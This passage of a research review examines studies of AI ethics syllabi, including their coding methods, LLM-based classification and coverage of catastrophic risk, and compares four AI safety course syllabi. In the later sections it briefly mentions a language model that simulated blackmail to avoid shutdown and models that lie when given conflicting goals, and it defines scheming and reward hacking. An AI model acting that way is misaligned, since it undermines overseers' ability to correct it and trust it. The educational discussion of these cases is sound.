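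The 31% for the humanities has a similar explanation, because that group includes communication and media studies departments. More surprisingly, humanities courses had slightly less philosophy than computer science courses. Philosophy departments are presumably in the same group, so their courses may be averaged with media courses that contain very little moral theory.

The regional results need even more caution. The totals in the abstract add up to 173 courses, seven more than the study contains. The abstract gives 36 courses for Europe and 10 for regions other than North America, Europe and Asia, whereas the paper's main table gives 33 and 6, for a correct total of 166. The regional charts still use 36 for Europe. An error of three courses would hardly change the European averages, but some other regions have very few courses. For instance, the finding that Oceania emphasises philosophy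 most is based on five courses.

### Do the three kinds of teaching exist?

Javed and colleagues also tried to measure which abilities the courses aim to develop. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of learning goals in six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. For each level, they took a published list of verbs and counted how often those words appeared in each syllabus. A 250-word syllabus with five words from the "evaluate" list would score 5/250, or 0.02, for that level.

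They then combined departments, topics and levels into a model called BAG, for Build, Assess and Govern.

| | Build | Assess | Govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | Computer science | Multidisciplinary | Humanities and law |
| Topics | Responsibility, applications | Philosophy, applications | Media and society, data security |
| Levels of learning | Create, apply | Evaluate, analyse | Understand, remember |

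According to the model, future engineers learn to design systems but not to judge whether those systems are legal or desirable. Future lawyers learn rules and risks but get little practice weighing them against benefits. Javed and colleagues recommend that students take a general ethics module taught by instructors from several disciplines, then one that an expert designs for the students' own profession.

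That may be good advice, but the word counts are a poor basis for claims about ability. The list puts "explain" in four of the six levels. "Read" and "write" count as remembering, so a philosophy course with many readings and essays could appear to teach mostly memorisation. "Grade" counts as evaluating and "lecture" as creating. The paper doesn't discuss whether the program distinguished verbs from nouns. If it didn't, a section on grading would have raised a syllabus's score for evaluation.

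The published shares also fit the model only partly. Each row of the next table adds up to 100%, so if all four types of department emphasised a level equally, each would have 25% in that row.

| Level | Computer science | Humanities | Law | Multidisciplinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 32% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Apply | 30% | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| Evaluate | 26% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Analyse | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
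| Understand | 22% | 22% | 33% | 23% |
| Remember | 23% | 29% | 22% | 27% |

The label "Build" fits best, since computer science courses rank first for both creating and applying. Multidisciplinary courses lead on evaluation by only two percentage points and rank last on analysis. The researchers acknowledge that no topic favoured analysis and say they grouped it with evaluation because the two skills are related.

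Govern has the least support. The model groups law and humanities courses together because they are supposed to be alike on remembering and understanding, but they differ on both. Law ranks first on understanding and last on remembering, while the humanities rank first on remembering and tie for last on understanding.

The paper also concludes that teaching methods often don't match learning goals. For instance, syllabi on data security emphasise remembering rules but rely heavily on projects. This comparison has the same weakness, because the researchers also identified teaching methods by counting words, using a scheme from a review of ethics teaching in medical schools. Most of the differences are only a few percentage points.

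That leaves the simpler finding that departments emphasise different subjects, which is plausible and fits the small number of jointly taught courses in the same sample. It doesn't establish that law students only memorise or that computer science students can't make judgements.

### Sorting syllabi into clusters

Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, analyzed 45 syllabi, a few of them from the crowdsourced list. They recorded details of each course, such as its topics, description, department and year. They then used a language model to convert the text into embeddings, which are long series of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Unlike LDA's word counts, embeddings can place "surveillance" close to "privacy" even if the two words never appear in the same syllabus.

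The study grouped the syllabi using k-means clustering, which treats each embedding as a point in space. The program starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

As with LDA, someone has to choose the number of groups. Hooper and Lunn tried every number from two to ten and compared the results partly by silhouette score. For each syllabus, the score uses the average distance to others in the same cluster (a) and to those in the nearest other cluster (b):

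silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 2 and b is 3, the score is 1/3. A score near 1 means a syllabus clearly belongs to its cluster, and a score below 0 suggests it would fit better in another.

Two clusters worked best, one containing general or philosophical topics and the other technical or specific ones. Hooper and Lunn also ran LDA and found that "data", "bias", "privacy" and "fairness" were the most prominent words across the collection, which broadly agrees with the hand-coded studies. They report that topics changed after ChatGPT's release, but the text doesn't describe the change.

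The paper is very short and doesn't give the silhouette scores or the number of syllabi in each cluster. These omissions matter because k-means always produces as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data has no natural groups. Two was also the smallest number the researchers tried, so the result may just mean that the syllabi don't divide neatly into more groups.

Even well-separated clusters may not mean much. Cline and colleagues also used k-means to cluster their readings, and every text was closer to the average of its own cluster than to that of any other. But when they looked at the readings in each cluster, they couldn't work out what the clusters were about, even though they had chosen all the readings themselves.

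Researchers can answer more specific questions by coding syllabi by hand. Hooper, for example, found that only 9 of 285 topics concerned the environment, and a division into two clusters would be very unlikely to reveal something that rare. *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching*, a 2022 report, combined the two approaches. It used language-processing software on descriptions and syllabi from 503 courses in 16 countries, alongside close reading and an analysis of policy documents.

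### A language model as department chair

Researchers can give a language model a codebook or scoring guide and have it judge each document, much as a human coder would. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge 24 syllabi in this way. The syllabi came from 16 US institutions, including two Hispanic-serving institutions and one historically Black one.

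A team of seven developed the scoring guide over ten weeks. It has 20 criteria, each scored from 0 (not evident) to 3 (fully evident). Some concern justice fairly directly, such as whether the course discusses possible harms and whether people with impaired sight or hearing can use its resources. Others are less closely related to justice, such as whether the syllabus says how long the course lasts and whether the instructor has tenure. The researchers argue that leaving out an instructor's status can hide who has power in the classroom.

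The model scored the syllabi in four simulated roles: an instructor, a department chair, an evaluator from inside the university and one from outside. The instructor and the internal evaluator gave similar scores on the criteria most closely linked to justice. The chair gave much lower scores, especially for accessibility and the range of perspectives. The researchers describe the overall agreement among the roles as weak to moderate but report no statistic for it.

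They suggest that real administrators may give justice less priority than teachers do. The scores can't support this, because no administrators or teachers scored the syllabi. The model's instructions for the chair, the instructor and the internal evaluator were almost identical apart from the description of the role, so the differences in scores may reflect the model's stereotype of a department chair, or random variation between runs.

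Clear course goals and the instructor's tenure status received some of the lowest scores. The researchers also found that many syllabi lacked accessibility measures. Their results on justice are inconsistent. By one count, 14 of the 24 courses included elements of justice, yet the paper also lists justice among the least covered themes. The result apparently depends on whether a course has to name justice or only cover something related to it.

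The researchers checked the model's counts of themes by hand but didn't compare its scores on the 20 criteria with people's scores. They had already assessed some syllabi by hand while developing the guide, so a small comparison would have needed little extra work.

### How can researchers check a model's coding?

A study of the course catalogue at Vrije Universiteit Brussel is a better example of checking, although it wasn't about ethics. In *Scalable Classification of Course Information Sheets Using Large Language Models*, Verbeken, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 4,684 official course descriptions into three levels of risk, based on how easily students could use AI to do the assessed work without permission.

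The team first labelled 30 descriptions by hand, from subjects as different as medicine and engineering. They then ran the model on the same 30, looked for patterns in its mistakes and rewrote the instructions. Over five rounds of this, the model's agreement with the hand labels rose from 19 of 30 (63%) to 26 of 30 (87%).

The 87% probably overstates the accuracy for the whole catalogue, because the team had rewritten the instructions to fix mistakes on those same descriptions. A fairer test would use a second set of descriptions that nobody had looked at while writing the instructions. The sample is also small. Even with a fresh set, 26 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 95%.

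The full scan produced errors that had been rare in the sample. For example, the model often treated supervised internships as unsupervised work because they took place off campus. Staff checked about 1% of the reports before sending them to instructors. They estimated that at most about 1% of reports contained claims with no basis in the course description. Running the model again sometimes gave the same description a different label.

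This last problem makes it harder to measure trends. A few months later, the team scanned the next academic year's catalogue with the same instructions, and the share of courses in the highest risk category fell from 60% to 48%. But among the 3,892 courses they could match across both years, the share fell only from 62% to 55%. About 30% of the matched courses moved to a higher or lower category. Many instructors had probably revised their descriptions after receiving the first report, but some of the changes could be random. Verbeken and colleagues could have estimated how many were random by scanning one year's catalogue twice.

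As with human coders, simple agreement is misleading for rare subjects. Aljedaani and Parthasarathy found AI ethics in 83 of 955 syllabi, so a program that labeled every syllabus "no ethics" would agree with them on 91% of the syllabi.

Precision and recall avoid this problem. Precision is the share of flagged syllabi that include the subject, and recall is the share of relevant syllabi that the program finds. If a program flagged 100 of the 955 syllabi and was right about 70 of them, its precision would be 70%. Its recall would be 84%, because it found 70 of the 83 relevant syllabi. A student project at the University of Michigan uses both measures, along with F1, which combines them into one number. In *Large-Scale Validation of Automated Course Logistics Extraction from Syllabi*, Gold, Wang and Dumlao compare a language model's answers with labels from two people who read each syllabus.

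Newer models would probably make fewer reading errors than GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, but the documents would still be incomplete. In Brussels, some internship syllabi contained so little about assessment that the model had to guess how much supervision students received.

### Is the extra scale useful?

The largest studies of this kind have looked at rules for students' use of AI, not at AI ethics. Chirikov (2026), in *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabi from one public university in Texas, dated 2021 to 2025. Doing this by hand would have taken about 3,000 hours, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). The share of course materials with instructions for students to acknowledge their use of AI rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29% by the end of 2025. Of the policies that mentioned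 drafting or revising, 79% banned AI for it, compared with 20% of those that mentioned coding and technical work.

A change like this would be hard to follow term by term in a sample of 50 syllabi. But a large sample isn't necessarily representative, and all of these courses came from one university. The same is true of *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), which uses 44,876 syllabi from a university in the Midwest. *Course-Skill Atlas* (2024) covers many more institutions. About 29% of its roughly 2.8 million US syllabi come from public two-year colleges, which studies of AI ethics rarely include.

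Researchers hardly need a computer's speed to study stand-alone AI ethics courses. The estimate of 3,000 hours comes to just under six minutes per syllabus. At that rate, one person could code the 166 syllabi in Javed and colleagues' study in about 16 hours. Even if ethics topics took five times as long, two people could each code all of them in a couple of weeks and report how often they agreed.

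Automation would help more with finding ethics content in technical courses, where researchers have to search thousands of documents for a few sentences. It would also let them apply one codebook to every collection with little effort, which could show how much of the gap between figures such as 12% and 8.7% comes from different definitions. Language models suit this work better than LDA because they can follow a definition and consider context. LDA counts the word "law" even in a sentence saying that a course does not cover law.

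But the definition has to be precise. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that an official of the Texas A&M University System asked an AI tool how many courses at one of its universities discussed feminism, and got a different number each time she reworded the question. Human coders would probably disagree too if nobody told them whether one reading on feminism was enough for a course to count. Researchers can settle such questions in advance in a codebook, and run several versions of it to test how much the results depend on its wording.

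Language models can also refuse to process a document. The researchers at the Midwestern university had to leave out six of more than 44,000 syllabi because sensitive content triggered the model's safeguards. So few omissions make no difference to their results, but a collection of ethics courses might lose a larger share, since some cover weapons or abuse.

Finally, instructors may write differently once they know that software will read their syllabi. Texas A&M staff searched syllabi and course descriptions for words that might conflict with new restrictions on teaching about race and gender. Texas State University flagged 280 courses and told instructors to remove wording it did not consider neutral. It also gave them a prompt for an AI writing assistant to suggest replacements. An instructor could change the wording and still teach the same class, so researchers who later study the syllabi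 could mistake the new wording for a change in what students learn.

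## How do AI safety and catastrophic risk appear in the coded collections?

No study of AI ethics syllabi gives a reliable figure for how many courses cover catastrophic risk (harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control). The 2020 studies spread the subject across categories such as philosophy, robots and the future of AI. Only one newer study has a category for catastrophic risk, which accounts for at most 9 of that study's 285 topics. When researchers report "safety", they mostly mean making systems reliable.

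### What do the studies mean by safety?

The coded material includes at least three kinds of safety:

- **Robustness:** whether a system keeps working in unusual conditions or when someone tries to fool it
- **Misuse:** people using a system to do harm, such as running scams or developing weapons
- **Loss of control:** a system acting in ways its operators didn't intend and can't stop

Safety researchers make similar distinctions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) puts resistance to attacks and unusual situations under robustness, and tendencies such as dishonesty and seeking power under alignment. It splits misuse between two other areas, with detection under monitoring and reduction under "systemic safety".

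Catastrophic risk can arise in any of the three. Misuse, for example, ranges from writing a phishing email with an AI system to using one to help start a pandemic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends using "AI safety" for safety issues of any size and has "existential safety" as a separate term. A syllabus may therefore discuss catastrophe at length in a week on autonomous weapons and not at all in a week on safety.

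Reading lists don't always show whether a course covers catastrophic risk. ARCHES also points out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research agenda from 2016, does not directly discuss existential risk and seems to be mostly about accidents. A coder who searched only for explicit mentions of extinction would miss a syllabus that assigned this agenda.

### Where do robustness and misuse appear?

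The clearest figure for safety comes from India, where Mittal and colleagues found "AI safety and robustness" in 16% of the 75 courses they studied, or about 12. The category covers reliability, secure behaviour in real-world settings, and resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. It also includes safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error while limiting dangerous actions, and unspecified "emerging risks" from generative AI.

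Value misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people want, is the idea closest to loss of control, but Mittal and colleagues put it outside their safety category. They list it under concerns specific to generative AI (11%, or 8 courses), along with misinformation and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to hijack a language model. Depending on the overlap, between 12 and 20 courses had content in at least one of the two categories, which is at most 0.6% of the 3,395 courses in the study.

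None of the researchers' eight themes is specifically about loss of control or catastrophe, though their literature review mentions both kinds of risk. It cites a test in which a language model simulated blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and a Californian policy report that warned of biological and nuclear threats.

Military uses of AI are even more scattered across categories. Fiesler and colleagues had no safety category in their 2020 study of tech ethics courses, and put autonomous weapons in the category of AI and robots. Garrett and colleagues put them in the category of automation and robots, which appeared in 71% of the AI ethics courses they studied but also included job losses and self-driving cars. In the Indian study, weaponisation comes up under bias, as one of the areas where a biased system could do serious harm.

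Autonomous weapons don't belong to a single kind of safety either. A class might discuss misuse, such as a terrorist building one; poor robustness, such as a weapon mistaking a civilian for a soldier; or loss of control, such as a swarm that nobody can call back. If a schedule just says "autonomous weapons", we can't tell which of these the students discussed.

Some teaching about robustness may also be coded as professional ethics. Raji and colleagues write that AI ethics education often emphasises care in building robust systems. One of their examples of engineers' responsibility is the 1960 Chevrolet Corvair, whose steering problems General Motors neglected. A class on the Corvair would be about safety in the ordinary sense, but a coder could easily classify it as professional responsibility.

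*AI ethics education*, a 2026 scoping review by Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (separate from the systematic review with the same main title), has an explicit safety code. It found "security and safety" in 9 of 43 publications about teaching AI ethics, compared with 27 for bias and fairness. Only two covered "trust and human oversight", the category closest to loss of control. The review's literature search ended in 2024. Because the review coded academic papers, many of them proposals or theoretical essays, its figures don't show how many courses teach safety.

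### Where does loss of control appear?

Garrett and colleagues split this material between two categories. Of the 31 stand-alone courses, 8 (26%) covered "Future of AI", a category that included superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the singularity (a hypothetical point after which technology advances too fast for people to control or predict). Philosophy, a category that included the possibility that AI threatens human existence, appeared in 14 courses (45%).

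Some courses may be in both categories, so the two together cover between 14 and 22 courses. However, a course could be in the first category for discussing only the future of jobs, or in the second for discussing only human dignity. Based on the published percentages, the number that covered catastrophic risk could be anywhere from a handful to 22.

One of the debates in the "future" category was between Elon Musk, who wanted AI regulated before it caused harm, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were harmful. An instructor could also use this debate in a class on law and policy, so it doesn't clearly belong to one category.

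Javed and colleagues ran a topic model on 166 syllabi and found no safety topic. The words "robot", "machine" and "future" appeared in the philosophy topic. The researchers suggest that these words may reflect concern about machines becoming superior to humans, and cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They also suggest that the words may refer to attempts to program ethics into machines, or to the ethics of using robots for work, elder care or war. Only the first interpretation is close to loss of control, and we can't tell from the word list how much of the topic it accounts for.

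*Superintelligence* itself is better evidence that some courses covered the subject. Much of the book is about how people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and Raji and colleagues found that computer science courses often referred to it. But an instructor may have assigned only one chapter, or assigned the book to criticise it.

Among the newer syllabus studies, Hooper's comes closest to measuring coverage of AI safety and catastrophic risk directly. Her category "Beyond the Horizon" covers AI's future potential and hypothetical scenarios. Its signal words include the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Nine of her 285 topics (about 3%) were in this category.

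Those nine topics came from at most 9 of her 24 syllabi, or 38%, and possibly from far fewer. The category is broader than catastrophic risk, since her checklist for instructors includes human enhancement under the same heading. She also recommends superintelligence, existential risk and global coordination in that checklist, so she evidently considers them part of a complete AI ethics course.

Other recent studies provide little more evidence about safety. In their abstract, Aljedaani and Parthasarathy don't list safety among the common themes of US courses with AI ethics content. Zare and colleagues code courses for technical systems, social harms and workplace skills, so loss of control would be one social harm among many. The main search phrases in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* were about fairness and ethics, so its sample is a poor place to look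 for safety courses.

### How would each study code the same week?

Suppose a course called "AI and Society" has a week titled "Can we keep control of advanced AI?" Students read a chapter of *Superintelligence* and a news report about the language model that simulated blackmail. The course also has weeks on biased algorithms and the future of work. The table shows how each study would probably treat the week on control.

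| Study | Probable category | Visible effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | AI and algorithms | None, because the week on bias could already put the course in this category |
| Garrett and colleagues | Future of AI, or philosophy | None if it goes under "future", where the week on work could already count |
| Javed and colleagues | Mostly philosophy | A slightly higher share for philosophy |
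| Raji and colleagues | No list of topics | One more course that assigns *Superintelligence* |
| Mittal and colleagues | Generative AI, or safety and robustness | One more course in either category |
| Hooper | Beyond the Horizon, or current problems | One more topic in either category |

The week on loss of control is easiest to miss when a study counts each category only once per syllabus. Under Fiesler and colleagues' scheme, even ten weeks on the topic could leave this course's result unchanged.

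A week on loss of control still counts in a topic model, but it is very hard to see. If the week takes up 60 words of a 1,200-word syllabus, it makes up 5% of the document. Even if the model assigned all 60 words to a philosophy topic, nobody could tell from the result that the course had covered loss of control.

Hooper's scheme could classify the same lecture in three different ways, depending on its title. "Superintelligence and the singularity" would go under Beyond the Horizon, "Principles for human oversight" would probably count as practical guidance, and "An AI that resisted shutdown" would probably count as a present-day problem.

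This also makes her Beyond the Horizon category a poor way to track change. It covers only future problems, so classes no longer fit it when instructors replace thought experiments with tests of current models. The category's share could fall even as teaching about loss of control increases.

Real syllabi can be just as ambiguous. One course in the online collection *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi* lists "AI Safety" as a topic without explanation. It also lists "The Alignment Problem", which it describes as the gap between the values embedded in algorithms and human values. That description would fit a class on superintelligence and a class on biased hiring software equally well.

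### Why is there so little?

The simplest explanation is that AI ethics courses spend little time on loss of control. Hooper's study is the best evidence for this, because she had a category for futuristic subjects and used syllabi from 2023 to 2025, yet found only nine such topics. She may have coded some classes on current models under other categories, but there would have to be many of them for loss of control to be as common as bias or privacy.

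Garrett and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They built their categories from the syllabi, so safety would probably have become a category if many instructors had used it as a heading. But they left out categories found in fewer than five syllabi, so as many as four of the 31 courses (13%) could have had a week called "AI safety" without safety appearing in the published list.

The coded syllabi probably include some safety content under other names. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety and ethics as research traditions that often share terms but differ in their aims. It lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a way to reduce the risks that safety researchers worry about. Someone coding an ethics syllabus would probably put a class on interpretability under transparency, and could put a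 class on attacking a model to find its weaknesses under security.

Another possibility is that researchers don't look for safety because they take their idea of AI ethics from professional codes and guidelines. Javed and colleagues compared their topics with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics. Of 200 matches between the code and their topics' keywords, 77 were for responsibility and only 25 for philosophy, whose keywords include "robot" and "future". Garrett and colleagues also used guidelines to look for gaps in the courses they studied.

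But this can't explain why safety in general is rare. Hillis and colleagues note that safety is one of the themes on which major guidelines agree, and Mittal and colleagues included it among the subjects they searched for in learning outcomes. The codebooks lack a separate category for loss of control. Researchers could fix this by recording whether each syllabus covers robustness, misuse and loss of control, and whether it discusses any of them on a catastrophic scale. Hooper's collection has only 24 syllabi, so recoding it this way would take little work.

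The two 2020 studies used syllabi from 2019 or earlier, but researchers still rely on them. In November 2026, for example, Dougherty cited the 115 tech ethics syllabi as evidence of which topics courses most often cover. Newer syllabi may well include more on loss of control, but the studies don't show whether they do. Hooper's maximum of 38% is higher than the 26% for "future of AI" in 2020, but the true share in her sample could be much lower, and the two categories cover different subjects.

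Finally, researchers' search methods could miss much of the teaching on AI safety. All of Hooper's search phrases contained "AI ethics", so a course called "AI Safety" was less likely to appear in her results. If universities have responded to concern about loss of control by creating separate safety courses, collections of ethics syllabi would show little change.

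## What do courses on AI safety list in their syllabi?

Nobody seems to have published a study that codes the syllabi of AI safety courses, or even a count of the courses. Instructors have published individual syllabi and reports on their own teaching, and one paper briefly compares a course in Japan with others. The computer science courses with detailed public schedules spend most of their time on how to train, attack, test and monitor AI models. These courses share several subjects with AI ethics courses, such as jobs, weapons and regulation, but have little or nothing on bias.

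### The nearest thing to a survey

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, reviewed public syllabi and course pages to put their own course in context. Their review, which they call "illustrative rather than exhaustive", has six entries from outside Japan and three from Japan. The university safety courses outside Japan shared three elements: the basics of machine learning, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and practice in evaluating models.

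Tan and colleagues also rated how much technical safety practice each entry included, such as attacking a model or replicating a paper. Courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon got a "yes". All three Japanese entries got "limited", although one varied by section. The researchers conclude that relatively few Japanese courses connect technical skills with safety evaluation.

That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because most of the entries from outside Japan are safety courses, while the Japanese ones deal with social justice, human-centred AI, and ethics and governance. MIT's ethics course for engineers was also rated "limited". The ratings aren't entirely consistent either. According to the text, a Princeton seminar, COS 597Q, had coding projects based on safety papers, but its technical practice is rated "limited" in the table.

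Lists of courses are even less complete. Leike's *AI safety syllabus* collects readings and courses for undergraduates planning a degree, but the careers site that hosts it now directs readers to newer material. In *Call for suggestions*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak asked for advice on a new course, and similar courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford came up in the discussion.

A proper count would need several search terms because course names vary. The University of Massachusetts calls its course "AI Alignment" (Niekum, *CS 690S*, 2026), while UC San Diego's is *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025). Researchers would also have to decide whether to include teaching outside ordinary degree courses, such as a five-day course at Oxford (Barez, *AI Safety and Alignment*, 2025) and an eight-week reading group run by students at MIT (MAIA, *AI Safety Fundamentals*,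 2026).

### Four published syllabi

The four syllabi below come from a web search for safety courses with detailed public outlines. For variety, they include one course outside the United States and one for law students.

Barak's (2025) *CS 2881R* at Harvard lists 13 sessions, and Henderson's (2025) *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar at Princeton, lists 12. The Japanese course fits a standard semester into seven long mornings. *A template syllabus*, the introduction to the open casebook *Regulating AI*, sets out a 16-week course that other instructors can adapt.

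| Course | Level and department | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Graduate, computer science | Introduction; training language models; robustness and security; model specifications; content policies; recursive self-improvement; capabilities and safety; scheming, reward hacking and deception; economic impacts; interpretability; emotional reliance and persuasion; military and surveillance uses; possible futures |
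| Princeton, spring 2025 | Advanced seminar, computer science | Introduction; robustness and misuse; alignment; scalable oversight; interpretability; social context; monitoring and control; multi-agent systems; evaluation and red teaming; power, liability and regulation; economic impacts; student projects |
| Japan, 2024 | Graduate elective, science and engineering | Machine learning basics; generative models; overview of alignment; agent foundations and corrigibility; outer and inner alignment; evaluation, governance and artificial general intelligence; final presentations |
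| Casebook | Mainly law students | Topics include background on AI; speech, administrative, international, liability and contract law; disinformation and cyberattacks; regulation of comparable technologies |

Several of these terms rarely appear in ethics syllabi:

- **Reward hacking:** getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted
- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate
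- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems
- **Scalable oversight:** supervising a model on tasks that people can't easily check
- **Outer and inner alignment:** whether developers set the right goal in training, and whether the model actually learns it
- **Corrigibility:** whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down

Students do very different work in these courses. At Harvard, groups run a small experiment for each lecture. For the session on scheming, the planned experiment was to give models impossible tasks or conflicting goals and show that this leads to lying. At Princeton, two students attack a paper and two defend it, and the audience scores the paper before and after the debate. The Japanese students plan how to evaluate a risk but do no programming. The law students write a memo to a specific official who could act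 on their proposal.

### An illustrative coding

The next table uses the eight categories that Garrett and colleagues used for AI ethics courses, plus robustness, misuse, loss of control and governance. Governance here means the rules and institutions that shape how organisations develop and release AI, including companies' own policies. "Yes" means a session title, listed subtopic, exercise or learning objective covers the category. "Reading" means only a reading covers it.

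The table is only an illustration, because four hand-picked syllabi can't show how common any topic is. No second coder checked the entries. The casebook's entries cover its introduction and two chapters, one on specific areas of law and the other, *Threat 2*, on information disruption, so a dash there means only that the category doesn't appear in those parts.

| Category | Harvard | Princeton | Japan | Casebook |
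|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | No | Reading | No | – |
| Automation and robots | Yes | Reading | No | Yes |
| Law and policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosophy and morality | Reading | Yes | Yes | Reading |
| Consequences of algorithms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Reading | Yes | – |
| Future of AI | Yes | Reading | Yes | Reading |
| History of AI | No | No | No | – |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
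| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reading |
| Governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are close judgment calls. The philosophy entries for Harvard and Japan depend on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Garrett and colleagues' category includes ways to build morals into AI systems, but another coder might consider Constitutional AI purely technical. Law and governance have identical entries, so a real codebook would need a clearer boundary between them.

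A word search would do worse because it would count irrelevant uses of a term. For example, the Japanese course's learning objectives mention bias only in "bias–variance", a statistical trade-off between models that are too simple and models that are too flexible, which is unrelated to discrimination.

A coder who relied on session titles would also misread the Harvard schedule. Barak wrote in a mid-semester post, *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), that he would move the material on catastrophic risks to 16 October, but the schedule's title for that day is "Capabilities vs. Safety". The session on emotional reliance has subtopics about regulation and audits, which seem to be left over from an earlier plan.

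### Where do safety and ethics courses overlap?

The Harvard course has sessions on jobs, autonomous weapons, surveillance and persuasion, so it would easily fit several of the ethics categories. Princeton's suggested readings include a study of software that helps staff screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline, a subject that Garrett and colleagues also found in ethics courses. The Japanese course is narrower, and its weekly plan has no session on jobs, although Tan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which unemployment was by far the most common moral concern about AI among Japanese students, at 58%.

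The reading lists have less in common with those of ethics courses. Princeton's list is very long and consists mostly of recent research papers. It includes neither *Weapons of Math Destruction* nor *Superintelligence*, both of which Raji and colleagues found to be popular in AI ethics courses.

The Harvard and Princeton courses share at least four readings, including the 2017 paper on training a system from human preferences and the original paper on Constitutional AI. Princeton and the law casebook both list "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", which compares the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals to that of writing a complete contract. This is more overlap than one might expect across such different courses, but it is weak evidence about safety courses in general.

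The safety and ethics courses differ most on bias. It was the most common topic in the AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues studied, but none of the four safety syllabi has a session on it in the material coded here. Princeton's syllabus includes some related readings, such as a paper arguing that language models can't accurately portray identity groups.

In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, an instructor preparing to teach a safety course for the fourth time recommends that when students ask about sexist or racist algorithms, teachers present them as a form of misalignment that is already happening. This is meant to keep students from seeing ethics and safety as rivals.

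Henderson's course description includes the question of how to align AI with "the intention of their builder". By this standard, a biased hiring system is misaligned if the company wanted a fair one, but it could be perfectly aligned if the employer is happy with the bias. The Princeton session on scalable oversight partly addresses this problem by including the question of whose values a system should follow.

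Tan and colleagues define AI safety education as learning to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. They leave values, norms and effects on society to AI ethics. In the course introduction *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak says students should ask whether each safety concern would get better or worse as AI systems grow. An ethics course would be less likely to use this test.

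### Do the readings include critics of catastrophic-risk arguments?

The syllabi include few critics of catastrophic-risk arguments. Harvard's session on recursive self-improvement lists "The Case Against the Singularity", a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, but not among the readings to do before class. The same list has his 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", which argues that people underestimate how fast AI is improving. Even the 2020 essay isn't quite a criticism of catastrophic-risk arguments, because someone can doubt that a singularity will happen and still think AI could cause a catastrophe.

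Princeton's course includes debates, but they are about individual papers. The critics' job is to identify weak experiments and unsupported claims, as conference reviewers would. Many of the suggested readings show the limits of safety methods, including training from human feedback. If anything, evidence that these methods fail makes a catastrophe seem more likely. Judging by their titles, none of the suggested readings obviously disputes the idea of catastrophic risk itself.

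The casebook recommends an article by Seth Baum on how people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political purposes. Its note to instructors suggests a conversation about scepticism "and how to possibly combat it", which treats scepticism as a problem to solve. The casebook treats disinformation more openly, with a question about whether it is an existential risk at all. Its question about cyberattacks is how recent AI developments turn them into an existential risk, which assumes that they do.

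This may be partly because these courses also aim to bring people into the field. The template syllabus's stated goal is to get more early-career professionals working on AI safety, and Barak writes that he would consider it a great success if his graduates did so. That aim is reasonable for a professional course, but it gives instructors less reason to assign readings by critics who think the field's central worry is mistaken.

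A philosophy class could easily spend a session on two objections to the case for AI risk, both discussed by a commenter on *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*. The commenter suggests that the strongest objection is that the world doesn't offer enough leverage for a superintelligence to become much more powerful than people. The commenter is less impressed by the argument that advanced AI is a long way off, since this affects when the danger would arrive more than whether it exists.

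### What have instructors changed?

Much of this teaching is experimental. *About This Course* (2024) describes a plan for a graduate alignment course in which students would present subjects with a good published literature, such as robustness and interpretability, and the instructor would lecture on subjects that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. Most of the lecture subjects had never been part of a course like this. The difference in published literature may be why robustness and interpretability are easy to find in safety syllabi, while the rest of the content varies more.

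At Harvard, Barak moved some material because an exercise in which students wrote their own rules for a model took much longer than he had planned. He also worried about the balance between technical and philosophical material. He called the course a "tasting menu" because it covered many subjects briefly, but decided to keep that breadth for the time being.

He was also concerned about a conflict of interest, because he works part-time at OpenAI. He tried to bring in speakers from elsewhere, but found it easier to get them from his own company. The schedule lists at least ten guest lecturers, including four from OpenAI. The others work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Raji and colleagues would probably object that none of them come from a law school or a sociology department.

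Forty-four of the 65 students responded to Harvard's course evaluation (2025). The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department.

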